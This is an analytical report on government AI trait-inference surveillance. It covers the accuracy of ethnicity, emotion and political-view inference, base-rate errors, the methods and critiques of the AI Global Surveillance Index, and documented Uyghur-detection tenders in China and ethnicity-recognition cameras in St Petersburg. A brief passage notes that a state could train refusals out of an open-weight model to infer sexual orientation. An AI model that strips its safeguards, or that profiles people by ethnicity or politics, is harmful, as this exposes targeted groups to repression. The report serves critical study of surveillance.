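# Which States Adopt AI Trait-Inference Surveillance, and How It Spreads Across Borders

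## What trait inference is and how it differs from identification

Trait inference uses a model to guess an attribute that a person has not declared, such as ethnicity, emotion, political view or likelihood of causing trouble. Identification matches a face, voice or device to a named person. Both fall under AI surveillance, a broad category that includes facial recognition, smart policing, social media monitoring and "safe cities" (cameras, network, analysis software and a police command centre that vendors sell as one package). Democracies and autocracies both buy AI surveillance, but researchers have documented far fewer governments inferring traits. Most statistics count the broad category without separating trait inference from identification. Some lawmakers do separate them. The European Union, for instance, bans some forms of biometric categorisation.

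### From data to police action

Trait-inference systems work in much the same way whatever the trait. Someone collects data such as face images, voice recordings, posts, movements or official records. Annotators label each example, and training adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels. The finished model takes a new person's data and returns a label or a score. Software alerts the police if the score reaches a set threshold.

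*Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) described this chain for an unofficial London inquiry into China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It covers ethnicity analytics, software that labels a detected face with an ethnic group. Developers need thousands of Uyghur faces sorted by hand, which Healy thinks takes thousands of hours. At the other end of the chain, the camera maker Dahua built its policing software to send officers an automatic report when a camera picked up a face the model classed as Uyghur.

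The labels limit what the model can learn. If annotators guess who looks angry, the model learns to reproduce their guesses, whether or not the people in the pictures were angry.

Identification software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists stored for known people, such as those on a watchlist or in a national photo register, and returns the name of the closest match if it is close enough. Vendors often market ethnicity detection as an extension of this, but Healy, who works at the US research organisation IPVM, points out that developers have to build it separately. A Chinese study described in IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* supports his point. The Chinese researchers said the facial regions they used to tell ethnic groups apart were unsuitable for general face recognition. Identification errors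 are also easier to catch, because an officer can check a name against an identity card, but no card shows whether someone is angry or disloyal.

In practice the two combine. A system can first flag people as members of a group and then identify them. For example, a 2019 patent application by the Chinese company Megvii, cited by Healy, described an ethnicity classifier that could connect directly to the police's existing face recognition system. A system can also identify a face first, then pull up that person's records and compute a score from them. Identification may not need a face database. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of more than 50 models that read both images and text, reports that such models can link personal details across several images, potentially building an identifiable profile.

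### Ethnicity from faces

Software can sort faces by apparent ethnicity, and it does so well on good photographs. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and Bigun, 2026) surveyed systems that look only at the region around the eyes. The best published results were above 98% on two sets of controlled portraits and 83% on photographs from the web. No public test set in the survey covers the conditions of a street camera (distance, blur, low resolution, people who are not cooperating), so the published figures probably overstate how well the technology would work on the street. Laboratory results for Uyghurs vary widely. *DeepEthnic* (2019) lists a 2017 classifier that separated Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese faces with 99% average success, whereas the best figure in the study that IPVM examined was 78%.

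In trait inference, it can also be unclear what counts as a correct answer. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people in a huge collection of web images, acknowledges that no set of ethnic categories is objectively valid. Its labels record how a person looks to a viewer. An image entered the training set only if three models each confirmed the category its caption suggested. All three agreed with the caption for 33.5% of the candidate images of Black people and 2.7% of those of Latinos. Training and testing a classifier only on the confirmed images leaves out the harder cases.

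The errors also follow patterns. One model in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) classified 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. People struggle with some of the same groups. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), volunteers who named the race of computer-generated faces were less accurate on Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian ones. Such a tool can still be useful to police who want to find people who *look* Uyghur, but it classifies appearance, which is not the same as ethnicity.

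### Emotion from faces and voices

The evidence for reading emotion is much weaker. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

Newer experiments mostly agree. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, showed video clips to 148 Korean adults, recorded their faces and asked what they had felt. The software's joy scores tracked reported joy, but the link for sadness was weak or absent. The software did better at the coarser task of telling pleasant from unpleasant expressions. Before the analysis, the researchers had to drop seven people with implausibly high readings, a screening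 step that police cameras lack. When they checked by hand, they found that the software had registered eyebrow shape and make-up as sadness and naturally large eyes as fear.

In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers as they recalled moments of 22 positive emotions. Five of the emotions had no distinctive facial movement, and the effects for the rest were small. The researchers expect bigger differences between less similar emotions, such as joy and anger. The software scored 25 facial movements, but only 10 matched a trained human coder's scores well enough to keep.

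The findings are no better for fear and hostility, which security agencies tend to care about. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which the software registered mostly neutral faces, and fear least of all, even when a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) reports that emotion datasets contain many posed faces and that darker-skinned people get negative labels even when they smile.

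Published results for voice look better, often with accuracy above 90%, but Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, noticed that the same speakers usually appear in both the training and the test recordings, so a model can score well by recognising the speaker. They retrained seven published designs and tested them on speakers who weren't in the training data. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. One network dropped from 88% to 25% on a dataset with seven emotions, where guessing at random would get about 14%. A design built on a large pretrained speech model did best, with 90% on one German dataset, but it lost 26 points on the smallest dataset. Police will nearly always use these models on speakers who weren't in the training data, and even these tests used recordings of actors.

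Another problem is that most voice datasets record what a listener thought the speaker felt, which may differ from what the speaker reports. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on listeners' labels and compared the output with what speakers said about themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement for spontaneous speech was about 0.3 on how pleasant the feeling was and roughly 0 on how agitated the speaker was. Agitation is the relevant measure for a border guard looking for nervousness. Agreement rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about things that mattered to them personally, which is the best argument that speech carries some real signal.

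Governments acted on this idea before they had the software for it. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration began trying to spot terrorists among air passengers from their expressions and behaviour. A 2013 review by the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had not established a scientific basis for the programme, according to Biometric Update's *researchers say emotion detection based on biometric facial recognition not reliable*.

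### Risk scores from records

A risk score is a number or flag, computed from a person's records and behaviour, that marks the person for police attention. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform is an example. Drawing on Human Rights Watch, Healy writes that it pools data from many sources, including face recognition cameras and devices that log nearby phones, and flags people as potential threats.

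Outsiders can rerun a test on faces or voices, but they usually can't do the same for risk scores, because the police hold both the scores and the outcomes. A score predicts trouble that may never happen, and the closest thing to a record of trouble is an arrest or detention, which is itself a police decision. If a flag leads the police to detain someone, the detention then seems to confirm the flag. A fair test would need people whom the system scored but the police treated like anyone else, and a security agency has little reason to run such a test or publish the results. Any claim that a risk score works, whoever makes it, therefore deserves more suspicion than an accuracy figure for inferring ethnicity.

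### Politics and private life from text

Large language models learn associations between tastes, words and groups during general training, so a user can infer traits by writing a prompt instead of supplying labelled examples.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, using 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats from a debating site and about 2,000 Reddit users from partisan forums. From posts on non-political topics, OpenAI's GPT-4o guessed users' party with an F1 score of 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit. F1 balances false alarms against misses, and random guessing would get 0.5. Guesses from a single text scored only a little over 0.6. Pooling each person's texts and relying on those where the model reported most confidence raised the scores. On the debating site, posts about religion were nearly as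 revealing as posts about politics, while posts about sport or music were much less so. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, also beat chance.

These numbers may not hold outside the study. Half the sample was Republican and half Democratic, and all of them were committed enough to declare their allegiance or to win approval in a partisan forum. Real populations contain many people with no firm allegiance, and dissidents are rarely half the population. People who expect the police to read their posts probably also write differently from Americans arguing on Reddit. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, and newer models may well do better.

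Accuracy varies widely by attribute. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on invented profiles with text and pictures. The best model scored 99.8 out of 100 for sex, while every model scored below 6 for income.

Some researchers have tried to infer politics or sexual orientation from faces. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) summarises the criticism that their apparent success often reflects how people choose to present themselves in a given culture rather than any biological signal. When Datta and colleagues asked two commercial models whether the person in a photo was gay, both consistently refused to answer. Such refusals are a company's policy for its own service. A ministry that runs an open-weight model can try to train such refusals out of it.

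### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of a city's 1,000,000 people belong to a group that the government targets. A classifier correctly flags 90% of that group and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people the classifier flags, 9,000 belong to the group, or about 15%. This is because the group's base rate, meaning how common it is in the population, is only 1%, so the 5% of non-members flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of members flagged correctly. In a district where half the residents belonged to the group, about 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. In the 1% city, the developers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be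 correct.

A vendor could truthfully call this classifier 95% accurate, since it gets 949,500 people right, but a classifier that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, where one emotion model scored between 24.2% and 90.6% on the same speech, depending on the accuracy measure.

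Repeated scanning produces more errors. In one month, authorities in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia ran more than 500,000 checks on whether residents were Uyghur, according to the Xinjiang Documentation Project at the University of British Columbia. At the hypothetical 5% rate, that many checks could result in up to 25,000 wrong flags.

This detector is poor by most standards, but it may be good enough for a government that wants to control a group, because it narrows a million people to 58,500 and keeps nine-tenths of the targets among them. Officers can then check documents to find the targets. The harm falls on the 49,500 flagged people who have no connection to the group, and where courts offer them no redress, the state faces few consequences for its mistakes.

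Intimidation depends even less on accuracy, because people adjust their behaviour to what they believe the cameras can detect and rarely learn the error rate. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP quotes Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at KU Leuven in Belgium, calling China's monitoring of Uyghurs and Tibetans "a very effective psychological pressure tool". This is one expert's judgement of the whole apparatus, which includes DNA databases as well as cameras.

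However, a very inaccurate model of political loyalty might breed resentment instead of caution. Threats deter people who think that obedience will spare them, and if the model flags people more or less at random, keeping quiet won't protect them. Ethnicity is different because people can't escape the label by behaving well. In that case, the tool serves to harass people and restrict their movement whatever they do.

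### Offered, bought, used

A product can exist without police using it. A company *offers* a function when it includes it in a brochure, software kit or demonstration. An agency *buys* the function when it signs a contract that includes it. Police *use* it when they run it on people.

Each stage needs its own evidence. Healy found a 2020 software kit from the Chinese company Tiandy that included "the Uyghurs" among its possible results for race, which shows that Tiandy was offering the feature. A patent shows only that a company thought the idea worth protecting. Healy also quotes a tender in which the city of Suqian asked for cameras able to pick out Uyghurs. That shows demand, but a signed contract is needed to show a purchase. The Sanmenxia count is evidence of use.

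An agency can skip a stage or stop at one. Police may receive an ethnicity function they didn't ask for as part of a camera package and never switch it on. Another agency may download an open-weight language model and use it to infer traits from citizens' posts without buying anything, so there will be no contract showing this.

### Regime classes and digital repression

Comparisons between countries rely on democracy scales. Polity runs from −10 to +10, and researchers conventionally count 6 and above as democratic. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, combines expert ratings into indices from 0 to 1. An autocracy scores below a study's cut-off for democracy, a weak democracy scores just above it, and a mature democracy scores near the top of the scale. Any figure by regime class needs to be reported with the name of its scale, because studies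 set different cut-offs and the same country can be a weak democracy in one dataset and an autocracy in another.

Digital repression is a state's use of digital tools to watch, censor or punish people in order to deter opposition. Trait inference is therefore part of digital repression only when a state uses it for that purpose. The US airport programme was scientifically unfounded, but its stated target was terrorists. A state's regime class doesn't determine whether its trait inference is repressive either. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) covers Britain, the United States, Poland and Greece alongside Egypt, Sudan and the Gulf monarchies, although its chapters on facial recognition, phone searches and spyware concern surveillance more broadly, not trait inference specifically.

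## How many governments use AI surveillance, and how this is counted

By March 2022, governments in at least 97 of 179 countries had acquired some form of AI surveillance. The figure comes from the AI Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, first published in 2019. The index counts AI surveillance broadly and has no category for trait inference, so the 97 may include many governments that only match faces to names.

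### How Feldstein built the index

For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), one full-time researcher, helped by volunteers, searched public material country by country, in English and other languages. This material included news stories, company documents, academic articles and reports by campaign groups. The team sorted the sources into three tiers: major international papers such as the Financial Times, then major national media, then blog posts and other weakly sourced web pages. It used the lowest tier only when several sources agreed.

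For each country, the team then recorded whether the sources documented AI surveillance and, if so, which types. They did not score how heavily each government used it. Feldstein argued that so little is known about actual use that scoring it would introduce a lot of researcher bias.

*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) counts four types of AI surveillance: smart or safe cities, facial recognition, smart policing, and social media monitoring, in which algorithms automatically monitor millions of online communications. The 2019 edition did not include social media monitoring. The categories are broad. Smart policing, for example, covers data-driven methods for responding to incidents, investigating and predicting crime, and even sentencing. The 2022 edition leaves out cameras in privately owned places such as malls, private uses such as facial recognition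 on a personal phone, and automated border controls, which are common in airports.

| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
| Smart or safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media monitoring | not a category | 38 |

The categories overlap. In 2022 the 97 countries had 249 entries between them, or more than two and a half each.

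Part of the table's increase of 22 countries in under three years could come from how countries were counted rather than from new adoption of AI surveillance. A country whose only documented system monitors social media could enter the index in 2022 but not in 2019. The newer edition also covers "big data" tools, which need not involve AI. The entries rest on sources from as far back as 2012, although most date from 2017 or later. Feldstein admits that it is nearly impossible to determine which systems are in use in a given year, so a system that the police have since abandoned may still count. The rise in facial recognition from 64 to 78 countries is harder to attribute to the method, because both editions included that category, though better documentation may account for some of it.

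Counts also depend heavily on who is searching. In 2018 Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom, reported that 18 of the 65 countries it assessed had AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies. A year later Feldstein found such technology in 47 of the same 65 countries and described this as a rise. It is unlikely that 29 governments started using Chinese systems within about a year, so a more thorough search probably explains much of the difference.

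The 2022 edition is the latest, although the Carnegie Endowment's page for *AI Global Surveillance Technology* still shows the 2019 results. AI has become much cheaper and more capable since early 2022, so the number of governments using AI surveillance is probably higher than 97 now.

### Democracies and autocracies

Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* counts 52 of the 97 countries as democracies, using V-Dem's Regimes of the World scale, which has four classes. An electoral democracy has sufficiently free and fair elections and freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law and effective checks on the executive. An electoral autocracy holds elections that fall well short of the democratic standard. In a closed autocracy, the rulers are largely unconstrained.

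The 52 democracies make up 54% of the countries in the index, but estimating how likely a democracy is to use AI surveillance requires the total number of democracies. *Democracy Report 2022* (Boese, Alizada and colleagues, 2022) counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies in 2021. By that count, 58% of democracies (52 of 89) and 50% of autocracies (45 of 90) had documented AI surveillance.

Reclassifying borderline countries could alone reverse this gap of eight percentage points. Boese and colleagues warn that 20 countries are so close to the threshold that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 80 to 100. In the extreme case, ten borderline autocracies would be counted as democracies, and none of them would have documented AI surveillance. The shares would then be 53% for democracies (52 of 99) and 56% for autocracies (45 of 80).

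The 2019 edition gave shares for all four classes, again out of all countries in each: 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. These figures aren't comparable with the 2022 ones because, for 2019, Feldstein sorted countries by averaging three ratings (from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem) and set his own cut-offs.

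He concluded from the 2019 results that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries adopt AI surveillance and that military spending is a better one. Of the 50 countries that spent most on their militaries, 40 (80%) had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28%). Military spending may not be the cause, though, because big spenders tend to be large or rich countries, which can afford more technology of every kind and attract more reporters.

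Feldstein singles out 67 "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic traits. He found AI surveillance in 44 of them (66%), compared with 53 of the other 112 countries (47%). He chose the 67 partly using his own qualitative indicators, and V-Dem classifies 29 of them, including Singapore and India, as electoral autocracies. The comparison suggests that AI surveillance is common in the middle of the democratic spectrum, but it doesn't separate weak democracies from electoral autocracies.

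### What an entry can mean

The index counts a country the same way whether it has a small trial or a nationwide network. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase surveillance system. Marseille's project with another Chinese company, ZTE, had nearly 1,000 cameras by 2019. Chinese authorities have combined biometric surveillance and social media monitoring to control the entire region of Xinjiang. Any one of these would be enough to put a country in the index.

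Some systems barely exist. An expert in Thailand told Feldstein that a minister had boasted of a smart city in Phuket that turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. In Kenya, a smart city project had made little progress after thirteen years. Even where the equipment is running, outsiders may not know what it can do. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), Feldstein said that security agencies often don't share data with each other, which obscures how well their systems perform, and he called for "realistic, empirical verification of capabilities". The description of his own dataset is inconsistent about whether the 97 governments "have acquired" AI surveillance or are "actively using" it, which is a stronger claim.

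The index doesn't separate lawful from abusive use either, so the 97 is not a count of governments that abuse AI surveillance. US police used facial recognition to identify suspects in the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and Indian authorities have used it to track down protesters. The index counts both in the same way. Feldstein chose not to separate them because governments hide so much that he could rarely establish what they were doing with their systems, let alone whether it was legal.

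Three of the categories could include trait inference, but none counts it separately. Feldstein notes that some facial recognition systems estimate a crowd's demographics or mood instead of identifying individuals, but he puts these in the same column as ordinary face matching. Smart policing includes crime prediction, which can involve risk scores, as well as more routine data analysis. Software that monitors social media might classify people's political views or only search for keywords.

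The number of governments that infer traits could also exceed 97, because Feldstein's index excludes border control. It would not include a country whose only such system screened travellers for signs of nervousness at an automated border gate.

### IPVM's criticism

IPVM, the surveillance researchers who documented Chinese ethnicity analytics, reviewed the sources behind the 2019 edition, which Feldstein had made available in an open online library. Its *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* describes errors in both directions.

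Some of the systems counted as AI were ordinary video cameras. The sources included case studies from 2009 about simple cameras without AI that the manufacturer Axis had supplied in China and South Korea. A 2013 case from Argentina involved licence plate recognition, but another company supplied it and Axis provided only basic cameras. One of the Canadian sources was about shopping malls, not the government, testing facial recognition.

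IPVM also thought the index missed a great deal, because the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. Shoppers in the United States could order the same facial recognition camera that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang.

Feldstein accepted the first set of criticisms and removed the Axis products and the mall article. He also relabelled some sources as "smart city (non-surveillance)" to make clear that they didn't count. One of these was about Markham, a Canadian city that used sensors to find leaking water pipes. He said this source had never counted towards Canada's entry.

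He opposed expanding the index to every country where AI cameras are on sale, saying he wanted to document government use at scale. He argued that researchers learn little from a police department with a few standalone cameras, but more from 1,000 facial recognition cameras linked to a command centre.

Feldstein is right to leave out products that are merely on sale, but his answer fits badly with his method, because if scale matters, the index needs a minimum size for a system to count, and the 2019 paper doesn't set one. IPVM's complaint that the index makes China's use look comparable to that of Western democracies is harder to answer. Figures such as 51% of liberal democracies against 37% of closed autocracies are shares of countries, so China counts the same as a state with a modest city project.

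IPVM checked only a handful of countries, so its critique shows that the index contained errors but not how many. Feldstein said future versions would include his corrections.

### Where the evidence is easier to find

A count from public sources misses any system that nobody has reported, and journalists in closed countries publish less about the police. Companies also skew the count, because Huawei has a commercial reason to advertise its safe cities while other suppliers keep their documents out of public view.

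The 2019 edition contains some direct evidence of this bias. Feldstein lists eight countries where he found hints of AI surveillance but not enough verifiable data to include them: Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. V-Dem's ratings for 2021 classify six of them as autocracies and only Peru and Sri Lanka as democracies.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If researchers never record a system that doesn't exist, then:

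documented share = true share × detection rate

The detection rate is the fraction of countries with AI surveillance in which researchers document it. Suppose it is 90% for democracies and 70% for autocracies. The documented shares of 58% and 50% would then correspond to true shares of about 65% and 71%. Autocracies have the higher true share whenever their detection rate is below about 86% of the rate for democracies. A gap that large would not be surprising, given how little independent reporting comes out of Belarus or Turkmenistan.

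Democracies also withhold information about surveillance. Eduardo Ferreyra of the Argentine civil liberties group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles told Feldstein that governments avoid publishing contracts for new surveillance technology and delay or ignore freedom of information requests. Still, activists and journalists in Argentina can file requests and publish what they find. The index is good evidence that AI surveillance is common in both democracies and autocracies, but it doesn't show which use it more.

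### Scores for digital repression

Feldstein also scores countries for digital repression, and these figures run past 2022. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Joshi, 2026), which he wrote with Shreya Joshi, reports that 86 countries scored above the mean level of digital repression in 2021 and 91 did in 2025. The average score rose from 0.12 to 0.16 over the same period. Digital repression increased in countries that already repressed heavily, such as China, Russia and Myanmar, and in some that had historically scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

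*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) bases its scores on experts' answers to eight survey questions from the Digital Society Project, which runs on V-Dem's infrastructure. The experts rate how often a government blocks political websites, shuts down the internet, shuts down social media and spreads false information at home. They also rate how much it censors and monitors political content on social media, whether it arrests people for political content online, and how often parties and candidates spread false information. Feldstein combines the answers using factor analysis, a statistical technique that estimates a single underlying quantity from how several measurements vary together.

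The project's manual, *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact wording and explains that a statistical model turns the experts' ratings into scores on which zero is roughly the average for all countries and years. Feldstein's combined score appears to work similarly, which would explain why the average for a single year can be above zero.

V-Dem scored 179 countries for 2025, typically with five or more experts rating each indicator, according to the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*. If the repression scores cover the same countries, the share of countries scoring above the mean rose from 48% to 51%.

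That change is small. Mechkova and colleagues say that scores usually fall between −5 and 5 and can shift slightly between releases, partly because different experts take part. Errors for individual countries should largely cancel out in a worldwide average, unless experts everywhere have become more pessimistic. Tiny changes in scores can also alter the count of countries above the mean. In Feldstein's earlier scores for 2021, 11 of his 67 swing states were within 0.1 of zero, and Kenya was at exactly 0.00.

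Those earlier scores shouldn't be mixed with the new ones. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (Feldstein, 2022) adjusted five of the survey questions for how widely people used social media, but the description of the 2026 version doesn't mention this step. The older method could produce odd results, such as giving Colombia, an electoral democracy, the highest repression score of all 67 swing states, well above Pakistan and Iraq.

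Feldstein and Joshi write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the rise, but the scores can't show this, because none of the eight questions is about AI. For social media monitoring, the experts judge how comprehensively a government watches political content, not its methods. A ministry with hundreds of clerks reading posts could get the same rating as one that uses a language model. One of the questions isn't about the government, so a country's repression score can go up if opposition parties spread more false information.

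Governments can also repress people online without sophisticated tools. *Measuring Digital Repression* (Feldstein, 2023) ranks North Korea, Turkmenistan, Eritrea, South Sudan, Iran and China as the six most repressive countries for 2022. China is the best known of these for AI surveillance. Turkmenistan was among the countries Feldstein left out of the 2019 surveillance index for lack of evidence. It may have AI systems that nobody has documented, or it may rely instead on blocked websites and arrests.

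Feldstein and Joshi's account of how AI spread is also hard to reconcile with the index. In their 2026 essay, they write that a small number of repressive states were the main users of AI in 2021. Yet by March 2022 Feldstein had documented AI surveillance in 97 countries, most of them democracies. Both claims can be true if they mean AI used for repression, but the index never separated repressive from legitimate use, so it can't show that this group was small in 2021 or has grown since.

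Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) reports a fifteenth consecutive year of decline in global internet freedom, with conditions deteriorating in 27 of the 72 countries it covers. It doesn't isolate AI's contribution either.

Brendan Skip Mark, a political scientist at the University of Rhode Island, is instead trying to record individual acts of repression in the *Digital Repression and Governance of Networks and Surveillance (DRAGONS) Dataset*, including whether each act happened, where, who the target was and who was responsible. Other researchers can check these records against their sources more easily than they can check an expert's overall impression. But if the sources are public, acts of repression will still be easier to find in countries with a free press.

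## Where governments are documented inferring traits

Feldstein's index can't show which governments infer traits, so the evidence has to come from individual cases, documented in tenders, contracts, software manuals, leaked police files and officials' statements. China has by far the most evidence of this kind. Russian officials have said publicly that their cameras sort people by ethnicity. Agencies in several democracies have scored people for risk or guessed where they come from, and some of those cases are better documented than Russia's.

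### Ethnicity in China

In 2017 IPVM found a draft facial recognition standard from China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry wanted software that could classify faces as Uyghur or non-Uyghur. According to IPVM, the draft required only 70% accuracy. If that meant 70% for each group, then in a city where 1% of residents are Uyghur, only about 2% of the people flagged as Uyghur would be Uyghur.

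The ministry never published that draft, Healy writes, but the same year it issued GA/T 1400, a standard for police video systems. Under Part 3, facial recognition systems should detect "personal attributes" that include ethnicity and skin colour, though Part 3 names no ethnic group. The standard is officially optional, and the catalogue entry for a companion part, the Ministry of Public Security's *GA/T 1400.4-2017* (2017), classes that part as "recommended". However, Healy quotes a supplier of Chinese standards who advises customers to treat "recommended" as mandatory.

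Healy reads the ethnicity field as shorthand for Uyghurs. The draft supports this reading, but the case for it is weaker in some other standards he cites. One specifies a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a person is to belong to an unnamed ethnic group. He attributes that standard to Xinjiang, but the 4403 in its number is the administrative code for Shenzhen, on the other side of the country.

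Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that the camera makers Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision co-wrote the Chinese standard GA/T 1400.3. Context's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* reports that Dahua denied any part in the section that mentions ethnic groups. IPVM first reported that Uniview had co-written six police standards on ethnicity or skin colour, and later corrected the number to two.

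Public bodies then put the requirement into tenders. IPVM found 12 projects requiring Uyghur analytics between January 2018 and October 2019, all outside Xinjiang. The buyers included the provincial police in Gansu, the police in Beijing's Chaoyang district, a court in the southern city of Yulin and an armed police unit in Qingdao. IPVM expects there were more such projects, because tender documents don't stay online for long. The tenders don't name the suppliers or show whether the systems were delivered.

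Several companies could have supplied the function. According to Healy, IPVM found a confidential Huawei report from January 2018 on Huawei's website, recording that Megvii's "Uyghur alarm" had passed a test on Huawei's video equipment. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* reports that Uniview's software kit had an ethnicity code that listed only Uyghurs. Alibaba's cloud service had a content moderation tool that could check whether a face in an online picture was Uyghur. Dahua had denied selling an ethnicity function, but IPVM and the Los Angeles Times then found references to "real-time Uyghur warnings" in its documents, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*.

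Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, has said repeatedly that it dropped minority recognition. It claimed to have started phasing out the feature in 2018. In November 2019 IPVM found a camera on the company's Chinese website advertised as able to distinguish Uyghurs from Han with at least 90% accuracy. Hikvision deleted the page after IPVM asked about it. According to Biometric Update's *Hikvision claims to have phased out minority recognition in biometric surveillance software*, the company later said it had removed the function through a firmware update and had never aimed it at a single ethnic group. In July 2022 it said again that it had stopped.

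Five months after that, Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, signed a contract that specified Hikvision products with Uyghur detection. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reports that the 85-page, $6 million contract, which IPVM obtained, included Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration". Candid.Technology adds that the order covered 210 cameras, along with drones and routers, for installation within three months. According to Bitter Winter, the software had to classify each person under "Whether ethnic minority: unknown, non-minority, Uyghur."

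Those three options make little sense in Hainan, whose largest minority is the Li. The software could only class a Li resident as "non-minority" or "unknown", or misidentify them as Uyghur. So the field probably came from a national template, and the county may never have asked for it. Bitter Winter accuses Hikvision of negotiating and signing such deals itself, but The China Project corrected its own article to say that the contract did not go to Hikvision directly. The contract is good evidence that a county bought the function and that Hikvision's product line still included it, but not that the police in Chengmai switched it on.

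In October 2023, a live Hikvision programming guide still had a field for whether a person was an ethnic minority, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*, and Hikvision again deleted the evidence when IPVM contacted the company. A month later, IPVM's *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities* (2023) reported that the company had won a state university contract requiring alerts about fasting. Hikvision's UK and Ireland office said it had not delivered that feature.

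The evidence that police have actually used Uyghur detection is older. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs by appearance and log their movements, and the 500,000 checks in Sanmenxia come from the same period. The number of forces running the software today is unknown.

### Ethnicity in Russia

In 2021 four Russian companies were offering ethnicity analytics, according to IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*. Neither IPVM nor Reuters could confirm that police used the analytics. AxxonSoft said it had included the function by accident and removed it. VisionLabs said it had sold no licences. NtechLab, whose software analyses footage from more than 100,000 cameras in Moscow, said it had never delivered the function to a customer. Tevian said it didn't know which of its partners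 used the function. It thought the ethnic categories were too broad and the precision too low for police to act on an alert.

In February 2025 Oleg Kapitanov, head of St Petersburg's committee on interethnic relations, announced that the city had bought licences to run ethnicity-recognition software on 8,000 cameras. Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* (2025) reports that he wanted to prevent "ethnic enclaves". The city has about 102,000 cameras and the licences cost 38.4 million roubles ($434,000), according to The Moscow Times' *St. Petersburg to Introduce Ethnicity Recognition Software in CCTV Cameras* (2025). That is about $54 for each of the 8,000 cameras, which many other cities could afford.

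By August the software was running. The Insider's *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras allegedly capable of recognizing the "ethnic affiliation" of passersby* reports that Igor Nikonov, a senior official in the city's IT committee, told a budget hearing that about 50,000 cameras could recognise six "races and nationalities". The categories include people from the Caucasus, Central Asia and East Asia, Europeans, and people of African descent. The Insider names the contractor as Hitech-Integratsiya, but it's unclear who wrote the algorithm or why there were 8,000 licences but 50,000 cameras.

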